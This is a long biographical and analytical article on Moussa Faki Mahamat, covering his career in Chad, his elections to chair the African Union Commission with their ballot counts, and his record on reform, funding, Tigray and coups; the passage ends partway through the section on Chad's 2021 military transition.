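# Moussa Faki Mahamat: his career from Chadian prime minister to chair of the African Union Commission

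## Law, exile and government office in Chad, 1960–2017

Moussa Faki Mahamat is a Chadian lawyer and politician who headed the African Union Commission from March 2017 to March 2025. Before that, he was prime minister of Chad from 2003 to 2005 and its foreign minister for almost nine years. Most accounts call him Faki, though some documents list him as Mahamat.

The African Union (AU) is an organisation of Africa's 55 member states, based in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Its highest body is the Assembly of heads of state and government. Foreign ministers meet in the Executive Council. A Peace and Security Council (PSC) of 15 member states decides on conflicts, sanctions and suspensions. It can also authorise peace missions together with the Chairperson of the Commission, under the rules cited in the African Union's *Communiqué of the 489th PSC Meeting on Boko Haram*. The Commission is the permanent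 secretariat, which prepares and carries out the member states' decisions.

The Chairperson of the Commission and the chair of the Union are separate offices. The Assembly elects the Chairperson to a four-year term, renewable once. *S.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat*, the African Union's official biography, describes the Chairperson as chief executive, legal representative and chief accounting officer, answering to the Executive Council. The chair of the Union is a serving head of state who presides for one year, by rotation. Faki never held that office, but Chad's president, Idriss Déby, did in 2016, while Faki was his foreign minister.

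### Exile and return

Faki was born on 21 June 1960 in Biltine, a town in eastern Chad, seven weeks before the country became independent. He studied in Brazzaville, capital of the Republic of the Congo. Financial Afrik's *Moussa Faki Mahamat, l'autre favori* (2017) lists a first degree in public law from Marien Ngouabi University there, with top marks, and a postgraduate diploma in 1986. It also lists him as a doctoral candidate at Paris 13 but does not mention a finished thesis.

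On 7 June 1982 the rebel leader Hissène Habré took power in Chad, and Faki went into exile. The date of his diploma means that he was a student for at least part of that exile. He joined the Democratic Revolutionary Council, an opposition movement led by Acheikh Ibn Oumar, an Arab politician from the Awlad Rashid. In 1988 Acheikh came to terms with Habré and returned to Chad to serve as a minister in his government, but Faki did not return with him. The profiles of Faki by Financial Afrik and the broadcaster Africanews do not describe what he did in the movement.

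Faki returned to Chad on 7 June 1991, nine years to the day after Habré took power. Déby had overthrown Habré in December 1990 at the head of the Patriotic Salvation Movement (MPS). The MPS became the ruling party, and Faki joined it. Under Déby, he first held administrative posts, as director-general of two ministries and then, from 1996 to 1999, as head of the state sugar company, SONASUT.

In March 1999 Déby made Faki director of his cabinet, the president's own office. Faki held the post until mid-2002, and while there he also directed Déby's campaign for the May 2001 presidential election. In June 2002 he became minister of public works and transport under Prime Minister Haroun Kabadi. He succeeded Kabadi as prime minister a year later.

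### Prime minister, June 2003 to February 2005

Déby appointed Faki prime minister on 24 June 2003, breaking an unwritten rule of Chad's multiparty politics that a president from the north took a prime minister from the south. Both men were northerners. Mey Mahamat, Adimatcho Aloua and Meusngar (2025) write in *Les grandes figures de l'histoire politique du Tchad* that Faki was the first northern head of government of the democratic era and that the choice surprised most Chadians. They suggest that Déby, under threat from an armed rebellion, wanted a northerner who could help to calm it, but they cite no document or witness for this motive, so it is an informed guess. Faki's successor came from the south, in line with the earlier convention.

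The office of prime minister carried less power than its title suggests. Chad's 1996 constitution, cited here from the Constitute Project's English text as amended in 2005, *Chad 1996 (rev. 2005)*, made the prime minister head of government, but the president appointed him by decree. The president also chaired the Council of Ministers, which defined national policy, and the government carried it out. Under article 92, the president could delegate "certain of his powers" to the prime minister but did not have to.

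Other articles further limited the prime minister's powers. He could chair the Council of Ministers only if President Déby expressly delegated the task, and then only for a set agenda. The council also decided the subjects on which he could issue regulations, under articles 100 and 101 in the Constitute Project translation. He presided over a separate cabinet council in his own right and could delegate some of his powers to his ministers.

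Practice seems to have matched the text. The Namibian's obituary of Faki's successor, *Pascal Yoadimnadji, Chad's PM*, said that Déby held much of the power in the country and directed Yoadimnadji's work. The obituary describes Yoadimnadji's position rather than Faki's, but both men served the same president in the same office. Mey Mahamat and colleagues also describe Chad's prime ministers as often subordinate to the presidency.

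In October 2003, while Faki was prime minister, the authorities closed FM Liberté, a private radio station, after it broadcast a report comparing Déby to Habré. The minister of public safety, Abdramane Moussa, signed the order, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press in 2003*. Moussa served in Faki's government, but that alone does not show whether Faki wanted the closure or had any say in it.

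Conditions in Chad worsened the following year. War in Darfur, the region of western Sudan that borders Chad, and doubts about oil revenue unsettled the country, according to de Bruijn and van Dijk's *Chad* (2005). Militias raided villages across the border and fought Chadian troops. Déby secured a constitutional amendment that would let him seek a third term, subject to a referendum, while the opposition boycotted the process. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2005* (2005), which covers these events, rated Chad "Not Free" and listed its national income as 210 dollars a head.

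Faki resigned at the start of February 2005, during a civil service strike. In *Question écrite n° 58920*, the French deputy Chantal Robin-Rodrigo (2005) told her government that his resignation had not surprised observers. She thought budget tensions and education strikes might have hastened it, and noted that the finance and education ministers had also left. In its reply, the French foreign ministry instead wrote of Faki's "replacement" and linked the changes to Déby's wish to restore order to the state apparatus and carry out economic and social reforms. France was then supporting Chad's request for a new International Monetary Fund programme, which would release European aid.

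The explanations are compatible. The government was short of money and faced strikes, and a president who needed foreign lenders had reason to change his team. A quarrel between Faki and Déby was also rumoured at the time, but neither Robin-Rodrigo nor the ministry mentioned one, and it remains unconfirmed. If they did fall out, it did not last, because Faki was back in high office within two years.

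Faki must have left office as prime minister by 3 February 2005, the date the ministry gave for the reshuffle, because the new cabinet followed Yoadimnadji's appointment as his successor by a few hours. Robin-Rodrigo's question, published on 1 March 2005, also treated the change of prime minister as recent news. Some profiles, including one by Africanews, end his term in February 2004, which is a year too early. Lists that give 4 February 2005 are at most a day late.

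### Foreign minister, 2008 to 2017

In January 2007 Faki joined the Economic, Social and Cultural Council, an advisory body, and its members elected him president the next month. He held the post until 2008, according to *New chair for the AU Commission* (2017), an article in the South African government newspaper Vuk'uzenzele. On 23 April 2008 he became foreign minister in the cabinet of Youssouf Saleh Abbas, the second northerner to serve Déby as prime minister.

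Sudan was the urgent problem, because the two countries had been fighting through each other's rebels. *Tchad* (2006), by the conflict-research organisation Crisis Group, described how Chadian officials from the Zaghawa, Déby's ethnic group, were giving sanctuary to Darfur's insurgents. Khartoum backed a coalition of Chadian rebels that formed in October 2006. Within hours of its founding statement, 800 men in 70 vehicles left their bases in Darfur and attacked towns in eastern Chad, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Power and Rebellion in Chad*. The coalition fighting Déby, the president Faki served, included Faki's old movement, the Democratic Revolutionary Council, still under Acheikh Ibn Oumar.

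Rebels coming from Sudan tried and failed to overthrow Déby in early February 2008. Mey Mahamat and colleagues count that attack among the reasons for Abbas's appointment, which they date to 2009 but which took place in April 2008. By the end of 2014 Chad and Sudan had a joint force patrolling their common border. Faki was minister while relations improved. Financial Afrik and Ibrahima Dia (2017) both wrote admiringly of him, but neither credits him with the reconciliation.

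Chad's influence abroad in these years came largely from its army. Chadian soldiers fought jihadist groups in Mali and served in the Central African Republic. The government also worked with its neighbours around Lake Chad to revive a multinational force against Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. Faki handled the diplomacy around these deployments. He served alongside the foreign ministers of Algeria, Egypt, Tunisia, Niger and Sudan in the group of Libya's neighbours, which tried to help end the Libyan conflict; according to Financial Afrik, he played a leading role in it. Chad's military effort did not always bring it influence. Dia recalls that the country failed to win command of the United Nations force in Mali and suffered a bitter defeat in the race for the presidency of the African Development Bank.

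The high point was Chad's first term on the United Nations Security Council. The council's presidency rotates monthly, and Chad held it in December 2014. Its ambassador in New York, Mahamat Zene Cherif, did most of the work. At the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Work Programme for December*, Cherif announced that Faki would come to preside over two debates, one on 16 December about the partnership between the United Nations and the AU, and one on 19 December about terrorism and cross-border crime.

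The council ended the second debate by unanimously adopting resolution 2195, on how terrorists profit from organised crime, including arms and drug trafficking, kidnapping for ransom and the illegal trade in natural resources. The resolution urged states to join the existing conventions and asked the Secretary-General for a report with concrete proposals. Argentina's representative, however, stressed that different bodies of law govern terrorism and organised crime, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2195 (2014), Urges International Action to Break Links* (2014).

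Faki's own speech that day, which appears as Mahamat (2014), *Security Council Open Debate on Threats to International Peace and Security*, is the fullest statement of his positions as minister. He presented the text as a Chadian initiative and the first resolution on the link between the two threats. He was most critical on the subject of ransoms. Without naming any country, he complained that terrorists still received them, directly or indirectly, along with political concessions from states whose citizens had been taken hostage, although both the AU and the Security Council had opposed such payments. He also argued that poverty and youth unemployment helped armed groups to recruit, and asked for development money as well as equipment.

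The AU's biographies of Faki date this presidency to December 2015, one year late. The French version plainly refers to the same meeting, since it dates the terrorism debate to 19 December 2015. Security Council Report's *Countering Terrorism and Transnational Organised Crime*, a forecast posted on 26 November 2014, named Faki as the expected president of the debate.

A second date in the same biographies is a year too early. They say that Faki chaired the PSC in September 2013 and steered a summit on terrorism in Nairobi. The summit took place on 2 September 2014, the date on the African Union's *Communique* (2014). In an opening statement published by the African Union (2014), the Commission's deputy chairperson said that the attack on Nairobi's Westgate shopping centre, which took place in September 2013, had happened a year before.

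The claim that Faki chaired the meeting is a bigger problem than the year given for it. This was a meeting of heads of state. The deputy chairperson addressed Déby as chairperson of the PSC, and the United Nations Secretary-General thanked Déby for convening it. Faki may well have prepared the meeting and negotiated its outcome, which included calls for a special counter-terrorism fund and an African arrest warrant. But when he described the meeting to the Security Council three months later, he said only that it had met under Chad's chairmanship.

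### What tied him to Déby

Faki and Déby were both Zaghawa and both belonged to the MPS. Profiles tend to lead with the ethnic tie, which surely helped in a state where Déby chose ministers partly by region and kinship, but it cannot fully explain their bond. In 2006 Crisis Group found Déby's own ruling circle split over who should succeed him, so belonging to that circle did not determine a man's loyalties. Faki's service to Déby is better documented. He had run the president's office for three years and directed a winning campaign before he ever led a government. As foreign minister he kept his post under five prime ministers, which shows that he owed it to the president.

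His own influence on policy is much harder to establish. Dia credits him with Chad's seat on the Security Council, its turn at the head of the ministerial council of the G5 Sahel (a security and development grouping of five states in the region) and, in large part, its year as chair of the Union in 2016. Dia wrote this while Faki was campaigning to lead the Commission, and gives no evidence of what Faki did to secure any of them. The chair of the Union also rotates, so a minister's negotiating could explain only part of Chad's success in obtaining it. Jeffrey Feltman, the United Nations' head of political affairs, thanked Chad for its leadership in the Sahel when he opened the December 2014 debate (United Nations, 2014).

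The 2017 profiles of Faki describe no case in which he changed Déby's mind or acted against his wishes. They show a trusted and long-serving representative, but leave open whether he privately helped decide the policies he represented. Déby valued him enough to sponsor his bid to chair the African Union Commission. On 5 February 2017, six days after the vote in Addis Ababa, Hissein Brahim Taha took over the foreign ministry.

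## Election in 2017, re-election in 2021 and the vote for his successor in 2025

The Assembly elected Faki on 30 January 2017 to replace Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, the South African politician who had headed the Commission since 2012. Its first attempt to replace her, in July 2016, had produced no winner. The Assembly re-elected Faki in 2021 and chose his successor in 2025. The same voting procedure explains all four outcomes.

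### How the Assembly elects a Chairperson

Each member state has one vote and casts it in secret. Under Rule 38 of the African Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council*, the winner needs the votes of two-thirds of eligible states, or 36 votes when 54 states are eligible. Abstentions do not lower this threshold, so they count against every candidate.

Under Rule 42, all the candidates may stand in the first three ballots, although a weak one can withdraw earlier. If nobody has a two-thirds majority by then, the top two from the third ballot face each other in up to three more. If neither reaches two-thirds, the one with fewer votes withdraws and the other stands alone in a seventh ballot.

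The last remaining candidate still needs a two-thirds majority, so states that want someone else can block the election by abstaining. If they do, the chair of the Union suspends the election, and the deputy chairperson of the Commission takes charge until a new election is held. The process is shorter when only one or two candidates stand. With two, the weaker withdraws after the third ballot, while a sole candidate has three attempts.

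A state loses its vote if it owes two years' contributions or more, or if the Union has suspended it after an unconstitutional change of government, such as a coup. The number of votes needed therefore varies from one election to the next. The Brief's *How AU Commission chair election is conducted* (2024) reprinted these rules.

### The failed vote of July 2016

Dlamini-Zuma did not seek a second term. Three people stood to succeed her at the Kigali summit on 18 July 2016: Specioza Kazibwe of Uganda, Pelonomi Venson-Moitoi of Botswana and Agapito Mba Mokuy of Equatorial Guinea. The West African bloc ECOWAS had formally asked for a postponement because it thought the candidates unqualified, according to Crisis Group's *Why the Choice of the AU Chair Matters So Much* (2016). ECOWAS may have had another motive, as World Politics Review's *Race for Commission Chair Exposes Regional Rifts Within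 the African Union* noted that West Africa had no candidate and, by some accounts, had tried and failed to add one late.

Venson-Moitoi led the first ballot with 16 votes, ahead of Mokuy with 12 and Kazibwe, who then withdrew, with 11, according to Brookings' *Stalemate in Kigali*. Brookings and World Politics Review both report that Venson-Moitoi won 23 votes in the next round. But according to the African Union's *Summary of 27th AU Summit Decisions* (2016), the last remaining candidate had 23 votes after seven rounds, with 28 states abstaining. The early accounts probably combined several ballots into one. Either way, she was 13 votes short of the 36 she needed.

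The Assembly suspended the election and reopened nominations, with a new vote set for January 2017. It also set aside the rule that would have put the deputy chairperson in charge and kept the whole Commission in office, according to the African Union's *Decisions and Declarations* (2016). The failed vote gave Déby, who chaired the Union that year, time to put forward his own foreign minister, Faki, though nothing shows that Déby wanted the vote to fail. Few people expected Faki's candidacy. In August, Crisis Group named five possible new contenders, and he was not among them.

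### Seven ballots in January 2017

A diplomat in Addis Ababa said that Faki's nomination arrived only hours before the October deadline, and that the Chadians had to go around the AU compound looking for someone to accept it. The account appears in *Who is Moussa Faki (and his president)?*, a profile by the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation.

Regions usually settle the choice in private before a summit, but this time there were five candidates. Venson-Moitoi and Mokuy stood again, and Africanews' *Chad's Moussa Faki is new AU Commission chairperson* (2017) also lists Faki, Kenya's foreign minister Amina Mohamed and Abdoulaye Bathily, a Senegalese United Nations envoy. Central Africa had two candidates, Faki and Mokuy. Mohamed and Bathily received most of the attention.

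The Daily Nation's *Amina felled by abstentions and broken pledges* (2017), from Kenya, gives the fullest count of the two leading candidates' votes:

| Ballot | Faki | Mohamed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 2 | 21 | 17 |
| 3 | 24 | 17 |
| 4 | 25 | 26 |
| 5 | 26 | 27 |
| 6 | 28 | 25 |
| 7 | 38 | – |

Faki led clearly after three ballots. When the other candidates dropped out, Mohamed gained nine votes and Faki gained one, which put her narrowly ahead. Between the fifth and sixth ballots he gained two votes and she lost two, so she was the one who had to withdraw.

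The conflicting totals in the press come from different ballots. Polity's *Chad's Mahamat to take over from Dlamini-Zuma* (2017) reported 28 votes to 24 in the "final round", but this must be the sixth ballot, the last with two candidates. The Daily Nation and the Institute for Security Studies report that ballot as 28 to 25. Faki received 39 votes in the seventh ballot, when he stood alone. Vuk'uzenzele listed those 39 votes alongside 26 for Mohamed, which was her score in the fourth ballot.

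He finished with 38 or 39 votes, probably 39. Citizen Digital's *Chad’s foreign minister secures top post at African Union* attributed the higher figure to a Chadian official, who had an interest in it, but the Daily Nation also counted 15 abstentions, which with 39 votes would account for all 54 states. The African Union's official notice, *Hon Moussa Faki Mahamat elected as incoming Chair* (2017), included no figures.

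### Blocs and patrons

The Daily Nation attributed the 15 abstentions to the Southern African Development Community (SADC), whose candidate, Venson-Moitoi, had made no headway. SADC had argued that southern Africa deserved another term because Dlamini-Zuma had served only one. The sixth ballot, between Faki and Mohamed, drew 53 votes, so SADC members had taken part in it. They abstained only when Faki was the sole remaining candidate. By then he had won over about 11 states that had not voted for him in the sixth ballot.

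Mohamed blamed her defeat mainly on the division between language groups, according to The Standard's *CS Amina blames division along linguistic lines for her loss*. Chad is a French- and Arabic-speaking country, and by the Daily Nation's count, four of the Commission's five heads, including Faki, came from francophone Africa. But Bathily also came from a French-speaking country, so the francophone states began with more than one candidate. Faki's rise from 14 votes to 24 is consistent with those states gradually moving towards him, but this cannot be confirmed because the ballot was secret.

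Kenyans also suspected their neighbours of abandoning Mohamed. The Daily Nation wrote that Uganda, Djibouti and Burundi voted for her in the first ballot but had deserted her by the third. But her vote did not fall over those ballots, so if three states left her, at least three others must have replaced them.

Morocco, which was about to rejoin the Union after more than three decades outside it, had no vote but favoured Faki. Its foreign minister gave a dinner in his honour on the eve of the election, the Daily Nation reported. *Inside the African Union race* (Townpress, 2017), an Al Jazeera report, quoted officials who said Kenya had handled the question of Morocco's readmission badly. They said Kenya had told Morocco's supporters that it favoured readmission, and told supporters of the Polisario Front, the Western Sahara independence movement, that it did not. The report also said that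 Mohamed's criticism of the International Criminal Court cost her support, and that some leaders saw Bathily as France's man. Most of these claims came from unnamed officials explaining the result after the election.

Déby's sponsorship probably mattered more than any of these grievances. Kenya spent about 350 million shillings on a three-month campaign, while Faki and Déby lobbied heads of state in private. The Institute for Security Studies thought private lobbying was the better method because the heads of state were the voters. Déby had just spent a year as chair of the Union, and his army's campaigns against jihadist groups had won him allies outside French-speaking Africa. Faki could also run as a consensus candidate, less "unpredictable" than Mohamed or Bathily on the issues that divided the Union.

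Déby's patronage also raised doubts about Faki's independence. Pro-democracy groups in Chad called the candidacy a "diversion" by a president who had cracked down on the opposition during the 2016 election. The institute saw no sign that Faki would confront the leaders who had voted for him if they rigged elections or abused their citizens' rights.

Faki pledged to strengthen "development and security" and spoke of an Africa where songs and factories would drown out the sound of guns, as DW's *Chad's foreign minister to lead African Union* (2017) reported. He also promised democratic governance and a fight against corruption, as did nearly all of his rivals. Security set him apart, because he could point to Chad's record and his own experience as foreign minister. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *New Faces in the African Union* (2017) expected his election to bring new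 attention to the Sahel. Shortly after the vote, Faki was more cautious, telling reporters that he had no "magic wand" for the Union's lack of money and slow response to crises.

### A second term without an opponent

Faki stood unopposed for re-election on 6 February 2021. He won in one ballot with 51 votes, while three states abstained and one was ineligible, according to Garowe Online's *Moussa Faki retains top AU post in unprecedented victory*. The Somali outlet counted this as 15 more votes than in 2017. The gain was more likely 12, since he probably won 39 votes in 2017; a gain of 15 would mean he had won that year with the bare minimum of 36. Faki said he was "deeply humbled", in a statement carried by CPNN's *New African Union chair President Felix Tshisekedi of DRC sets ambitious agenda*.

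Faki set out his own priorities in his candidate's manifesto, the African Union's *Vision of H.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat for the term of office 2021-2024* (2021), which appeared on 24 January. The African Union Commission's *Taking Stock, Charting the Future* (2021), from the same weeks, is the outgoing Commission's report on its four years, with recommendations for the Union as a whole. It acknowledges "uneven" progress on Agenda 2063, the Union's long-term development plan.

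Faki's manifesto for the 2021-2024 term is more candid than his promises of 2017. The African Union's French version, *Ma Vision pour le mandat 2021-2024*, concedes that the Commission's limits came first "from ourselves" and lists many administrative failings. Faki also blamed a shortage of money and a legal and political structure that gave the Commission, and especially its Chairperson, too little room to act. He said his plans would depend on what the member states decided.

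Faki's first priority was now administration. He wanted to finish the institutional reform the Union had begun in 2017 and make the Commission's departments work together. His second priority was financial accountability, with a tighter budget after the Covid-19 pandemic and prompt action on external auditors' findings.

"Silencing the guns", the Union's phrase for ending Africa's wars, came third. He wrote that the new term could be a failure if the Union did not substantially reduce the fighting in places including the Sahel, Somalia, Mozambique, Libya and Sudan. He proposed to do this mainly through early warning, prevention and African mediation, along with respect for democratic principles and human rights.

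The fourth priority was economic integration, above all the African Continental Free Trade Area, an agreement to open trade between African countries. He also promised to do everything he could to start at least one large continental infrastructure project, and suggested a railway, a hydroelectric dam or a ring road. The English text published by Jambo Africa Online then covers food self-sufficiency, poverty, the environment, and policies for young people and women. In that last part he listed the festivals, intellectual gatherings and diaspora meetings that the Union was supposed to sustain, and admitted that his first term had achieved little in this area.

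### The vote for his successor, February 2025

Faki could not stand a third time. The choice of candidates was also narrower than in 2017, because rules the Union adopted in 2018 rotated the post among its regions. Kenya's foreign minister, Musalia Mudavadi, said after an Executive Council session in February 2024 that central, southern and western Africa had already held the post, The Brief reported. Of the two remaining regions, eastern Africa came first alphabetically. The Executive Council therefore reserved the chair for eastern candidates and the deputy's post for northern ones (Hailu, 2025, *Implications of the AU Commission leadership elections for the AU’s standing*).

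Three men stood: Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Djibouti's foreign minister; Raila Odinga, a former prime minister of Kenya; and Richard Randriamandrato, a former foreign minister of Madagascar. Six member states were under sanctions, which left 49 eligible to vote, according to the African Union's *H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, H.E. Ambassador Selma Malika Haddadi, and 4 Commissioners* (2025). The winner needed 33 votes. The Standard's *AUC vote how heads of state voted* (2025) published the count from 15 February:

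| Ballot | Youssouf | Odinga | Randriamandrato |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 22 | 7 |
| 3 | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 25 | 21 | – |
| 5 | 26 | 21 | – |
| 6 | 26 | 22 | – |
| 7 | 33 | – | – |

Odinga led twice but never won more than 22 votes. Over the first three ballots, Madagascar's Randriamandrato lost five votes and Djibouti's Youssouf gained five, which supports Hailu's view that most of Randriamandrato's lost support went to Youssouf. Three days before the vote, SADC had urged its 16 members to back Randriamandrato, but he never won more than ten votes, so not all of them did.

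Odinga withdrew after the sixth ballot, as The Standard's *Raila loses AUC vote* reported. Youssouf then won with exactly the 33 votes he needed, while 14 states abstained. If he had received one vote fewer, the Assembly would have had to suspend the election, as it did in 2016. Hailu suggests that some of the abstaining states may have wanted a suspension.

Mwananchi's *How Raila Odinga fell* blamed disunity in eastern Africa, a united francophone bloc, SADC's late intervention and Odinga's age. The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2025) put more weight on Youssouf's advantages. He spoke French, English and Arabic, and his small country seemed less threatening than Kenya. Djibouti is also an eastern African, French-speaking member of the Arab League, so he could appeal to several groups. Kenya had lost two contests for the post in eight years, both to French- and Arabic-speaking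 foreign ministers.

Youssouf took over from Faki on 13 March 2025. The African Union's profile page, *H.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat*, dates Faki's term from 30 January 2017 to 30 January 2025, although it also gives March 2017 as the month he took office. These dates evidently mark eight years from his election. The Assembly had not yet elected his successor on 30 January 2025.

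## Eight years at the Commission: reform, war, coups and a disputed accreditation

Faki took over the Commission in March 2017 with few powers he could use alone. He could appoint envoys, speak for the Commission, accredit observers, recommend sanctions to the PSC and make the final decision in staff disciplinary cases. He could not suspend a government, set the Union's budget or make a state carry out what it had voted for.

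He also had limited authority within the Commission itself, because the member states elected his deputy and the Commissioners separately. Augé and Djilo (2021), in *New African Union Commission (2021-2025)*, point out that the reforms of those years did not increase his authority over the Commissioners, although the European Union offered a model for doing so. They attribute his easy re-election to his modest view of the job, since African heads of state were content with a chair who did not act like a president of Africa. They doubt that a chair with this view would overhaul the organisation.

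### Reform and money

Throughout both his terms, Faki had to carry out a reform that began before he arrived. In July 2016 the Assembly asked Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, to lead the reform, and in January 2017, at the summit that elected Faki, it adopted Kagame's proposals. Kagame wanted the Union to concentrate on fewer priorities, reorganise its institutions, manage itself better, get closer to citizens and fund itself.

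The clearest change was to the Commission's leadership, which from 2021 had eight elected members instead of ten, after the Union merged political affairs with peace and security, and economic affairs with trade and industry. Oronje (2025), in *X-Raying Moussa Faki's Tour of Duty at Helm of AU Commission*, counts the restructuring among Faki's successes. Augé and Djilo were less impressed, since the Union had combined departments without giving up any of their work. The Union then took on more work. The African Union's *End of Term Report*, the Commission's own account of the eight years, counts over 16 new institutions, including a free trade secretariat and a medicines agency.

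Faki's Commission also introduced merit-based recruitment in 2021 and eventually filled more than 85 per cent of its director-level posts, many of which acting directors had occupied for years. It completed a review of employees' skills only after he had left, keeping 617 staff and parting with 187, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *How did Angola perform as the AU chair*. The consultancy PwC had delivered an audit of Dlamini-Zuma's term and the start of Faki's in November 2020, but the audit never became public.

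The reform team also strongly recommended a much bigger change, which was to bring an AU court of justice into operation to check whether states applied the Union's decisions. The states opposed any independent body that could compel them, and left the monitoring to the Commission and their own representatives.

They had already made large promises about money. In 2015 they agreed to pay all of the Commission's running costs, 75 per cent of its programmes and 25 per cent of the Union's peace operations. A year later they adopted a levy of 0.2 per cent on eligible imports from outside Africa to raise the funds. They did cover the running costs, at least until 2021. Their share of the programme budget, in figures from the African Union, rose for two years and then collapsed:

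| Year | Paid by members | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16% | 28% |
| 2018 | 38% | 42% |
| 2019 | 45% | 56% |
| 2020 | 41% | 70% |
| 2021 | 21% | 75% |
| 2022 | 21% | 75% |
| 2023 | 19% | 75% |
| 2024 | 12% | 75% |

Members paid a smaller share of the programmes in 2024 than in Faki's first year. The Commission blamed austerity measures and a cap on members' contributions. Members' payments stayed at slightly over 200 million dollars a year while the number of offices grew, and running costs took a rising share of the total. The Commission lists only 17 states as applying the levy, none of them in northern or southern Africa, while Oronje counts 16.

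The Peace Fund did better. The Union set it up in 1993 but left it dormant until 2018, then revived it with a target of 400 million dollars for mediation, prevention and peace operations. By June 2020 the fund held 176 million. In his farewell speech in February 2025, Faki Mahamat told the Assembly that it had exceeded its target (Faki Mahamat, 2025, *Statement by HE Moussa Faki Mahamat Chairperson African Union Commission*).

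That was probably a few months early, unless he was counting pledges. His Commission's end-of-term report puts the fund at 341 million dollars in July 2024 and, elsewhere, at just over 92 per cent of its target, or about 368 million. Two articles from that summer give higher figures, 392 million in APAnews' *African Union Peace Fund raises 392m at Accra meeting* and 398 million in the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa's private sector boosts AU Peace Fund*. The institute added that pledges at the Accra meeting, mainly 210 million over three years from the African Export-Import Bank, would bring the total to about 610 million. An opinion piece in Business Report dates the 400 million to June 2025, after Faki had left office.

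Only 34 of the AU's 55 member states had contributed to the Peace Fund by mid-2024. The institute calculated that under a joint arrangement with the United Nations, the AU would have to find 375 million dollars to cover a quarter of one year's costs for the mission in Somalia. The fund had paid out only 39 million over two and a half years and still held about 400 million in February 2026, according to the African Union's *AU Peace Fund Board of Trustees Reviews Financial Status* (2026).

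Kagame defended the fund on other grounds. He called a recent United Nations Security Council decision on financing a direct result of the fund's revival, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *AU reforms show progress, says President Kagame at 37th Summit*. Resolution 2719 of December 2023 opened the way for United Nations money to support AU-led peace operations. If Kagame is right, the fund mattered more for showing that African states would contribute some money than for what it could finance itself.

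### Mediation in Tigray

War broke out in November 2020 between Ethiopia's federal government, which hosts the AU, and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which governed the northern region of Tigray.

Cyril Ramaphosa, not Faki, chose the first mediators. Ramaphosa, South Africa's president and chair of the Union that year, appointed three former presidents: Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia and Kgalema Motlanthe of South Africa. He described the appointments in a statement carried by the People's Assembly, a South African site that monitors parliament. The envoys visited Ethiopia in late November. The South African Presidency reported that Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed told them the operation was essentially law enforcement and would not last long.

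At a summit of regional leaders in Djibouti on 20 December, Faki endorsed the Ethiopian government's case. He said it had taken "bold steps" to preserve the country's unity, stability and constitutional order, which was legitimate for all states, according to The Independent's *African Union says Ethiopia acted legitimately in Tigray* (2020). An opinion article in the Daily Maverick, a South African news site, called his remarks blatantly partisan and accused him of contradicting Ramaphosa. The TPLF was unlikely to hear them as a statement of general principle, and he would later need its consent to mediate.

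The PSC was even slower, holding no session on Tigray until 8 November 2021, about a year into the war. Augé and Djilo attribute the delay to lobbying by influential states in Addis Ababa, and note that the PSC had not held a session on the conflict in Cameroon's English-speaking regions either. A different member chairs the PSC each month, so others besides Faki could have pressed for a meeting.

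His own main move was to appoint Olusegun Obasanjo, a former president of Nigeria, as his high representative for the Horn of Africa in August 2021. The Institute for Security Studies' *Hopes guarded as another envoy heads to the Horn* reported that analysts expected Obasanjo to concentrate on Ethiopia. Africa Confidential found officials on both sides unhappy with the choice, and quoted the TPLF's spokesperson, Getachew Reda, as saying it would be naive to expect the mission to work, given the AU's bias towards Abiy. Obasanjo's defenders answered that he had fought in Nigeria's civil war and served in the government that helped to end it. Faki later extended Obasanjo's mandate despite Tigrayan protests about the envoy's closeness to Abiy, declaring "full confidence in him", according to Prime Business Africa.

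The two sides signed a peace agreement in Pretoria in November 2022. *International Relations on Signing of Peace Agreement* records that Obasanjo addressed two colleagues by name at the ceremony, Kenya's former president Uhuru Kenyatta and South Africa's former deputy president Phumzile Mlambo-Ngcuka. The three were a broader team than the lone envoy the TPLF had rejected.

Oronje calls the ceasefire a "remarkable feat" for Faki's Commission. It was the Commission's strongest peace and security result in his eight years, and it came from a mediator he had kept on against advice, but it came two years into the war. When the parties met at the AU in 2024 to review the agreement, Faki praised their progress, but they were still discussing the return of displaced people and the disarmament of fighters, according to the African Union's *Peace Dividends* (2024).

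### Coups, and the exception for Chad

The AU's rules on coups are simple to state. Under the Lomé Declaration of 2000 and later texts, the Union rejects any unconstitutional change of government and suspends the country concerned. The Institute for Security Studies' *The AU reneges on its stance against coups d’état* lists 14 suspensions between 2003 and 2020, most of them immediate. The main cases of Faki's time went as follows:

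| Country | Seizure of power | PSC's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan | April 2019 | Two deadlines, then suspension after the killing of civilians |
| Mali | August 2020 | Immediate suspension |
| Chad | April 2021 | No suspension; conditions for an 18-month transition |
| Guinea | September 2021 | Suspension |
| Burkina Faso | 2022 | Suspension |
| Niger | July 2023 | Suspension |

Idriss Déby died on 20 April 2021, reportedly of wounds received while leading his troops against a rebel group, the Front for Change and Concord in Chad. Under the constitution, the president of the National Assembly should have taken over and held elections within 90 days. Instead, a military council led by Déby's son, Mahamat Idriss Déby, dissolved the parliament, suspended the constitution and gave itself 18 months in power. The closest precedent is Togo, which the PSC suspended in 2005 when Faure Gnassingbé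 succeeded his late father with military backing.

This time it sent a mission, led by Djibouti's ambassador and Bankole Adeoye, the Nigerian Commissioner for political affairs, peace and security. The PSC took its decision on 14 May. In the communiqué, the African Union justified leniency by citing attacks on Chad by "mercenaries" from Libya and the country's part in fighting terrorism around Lake Chad. It required that the transition last no more than 18 months, that civilians lead it, and that members of the military council not stand in the elections that followed.

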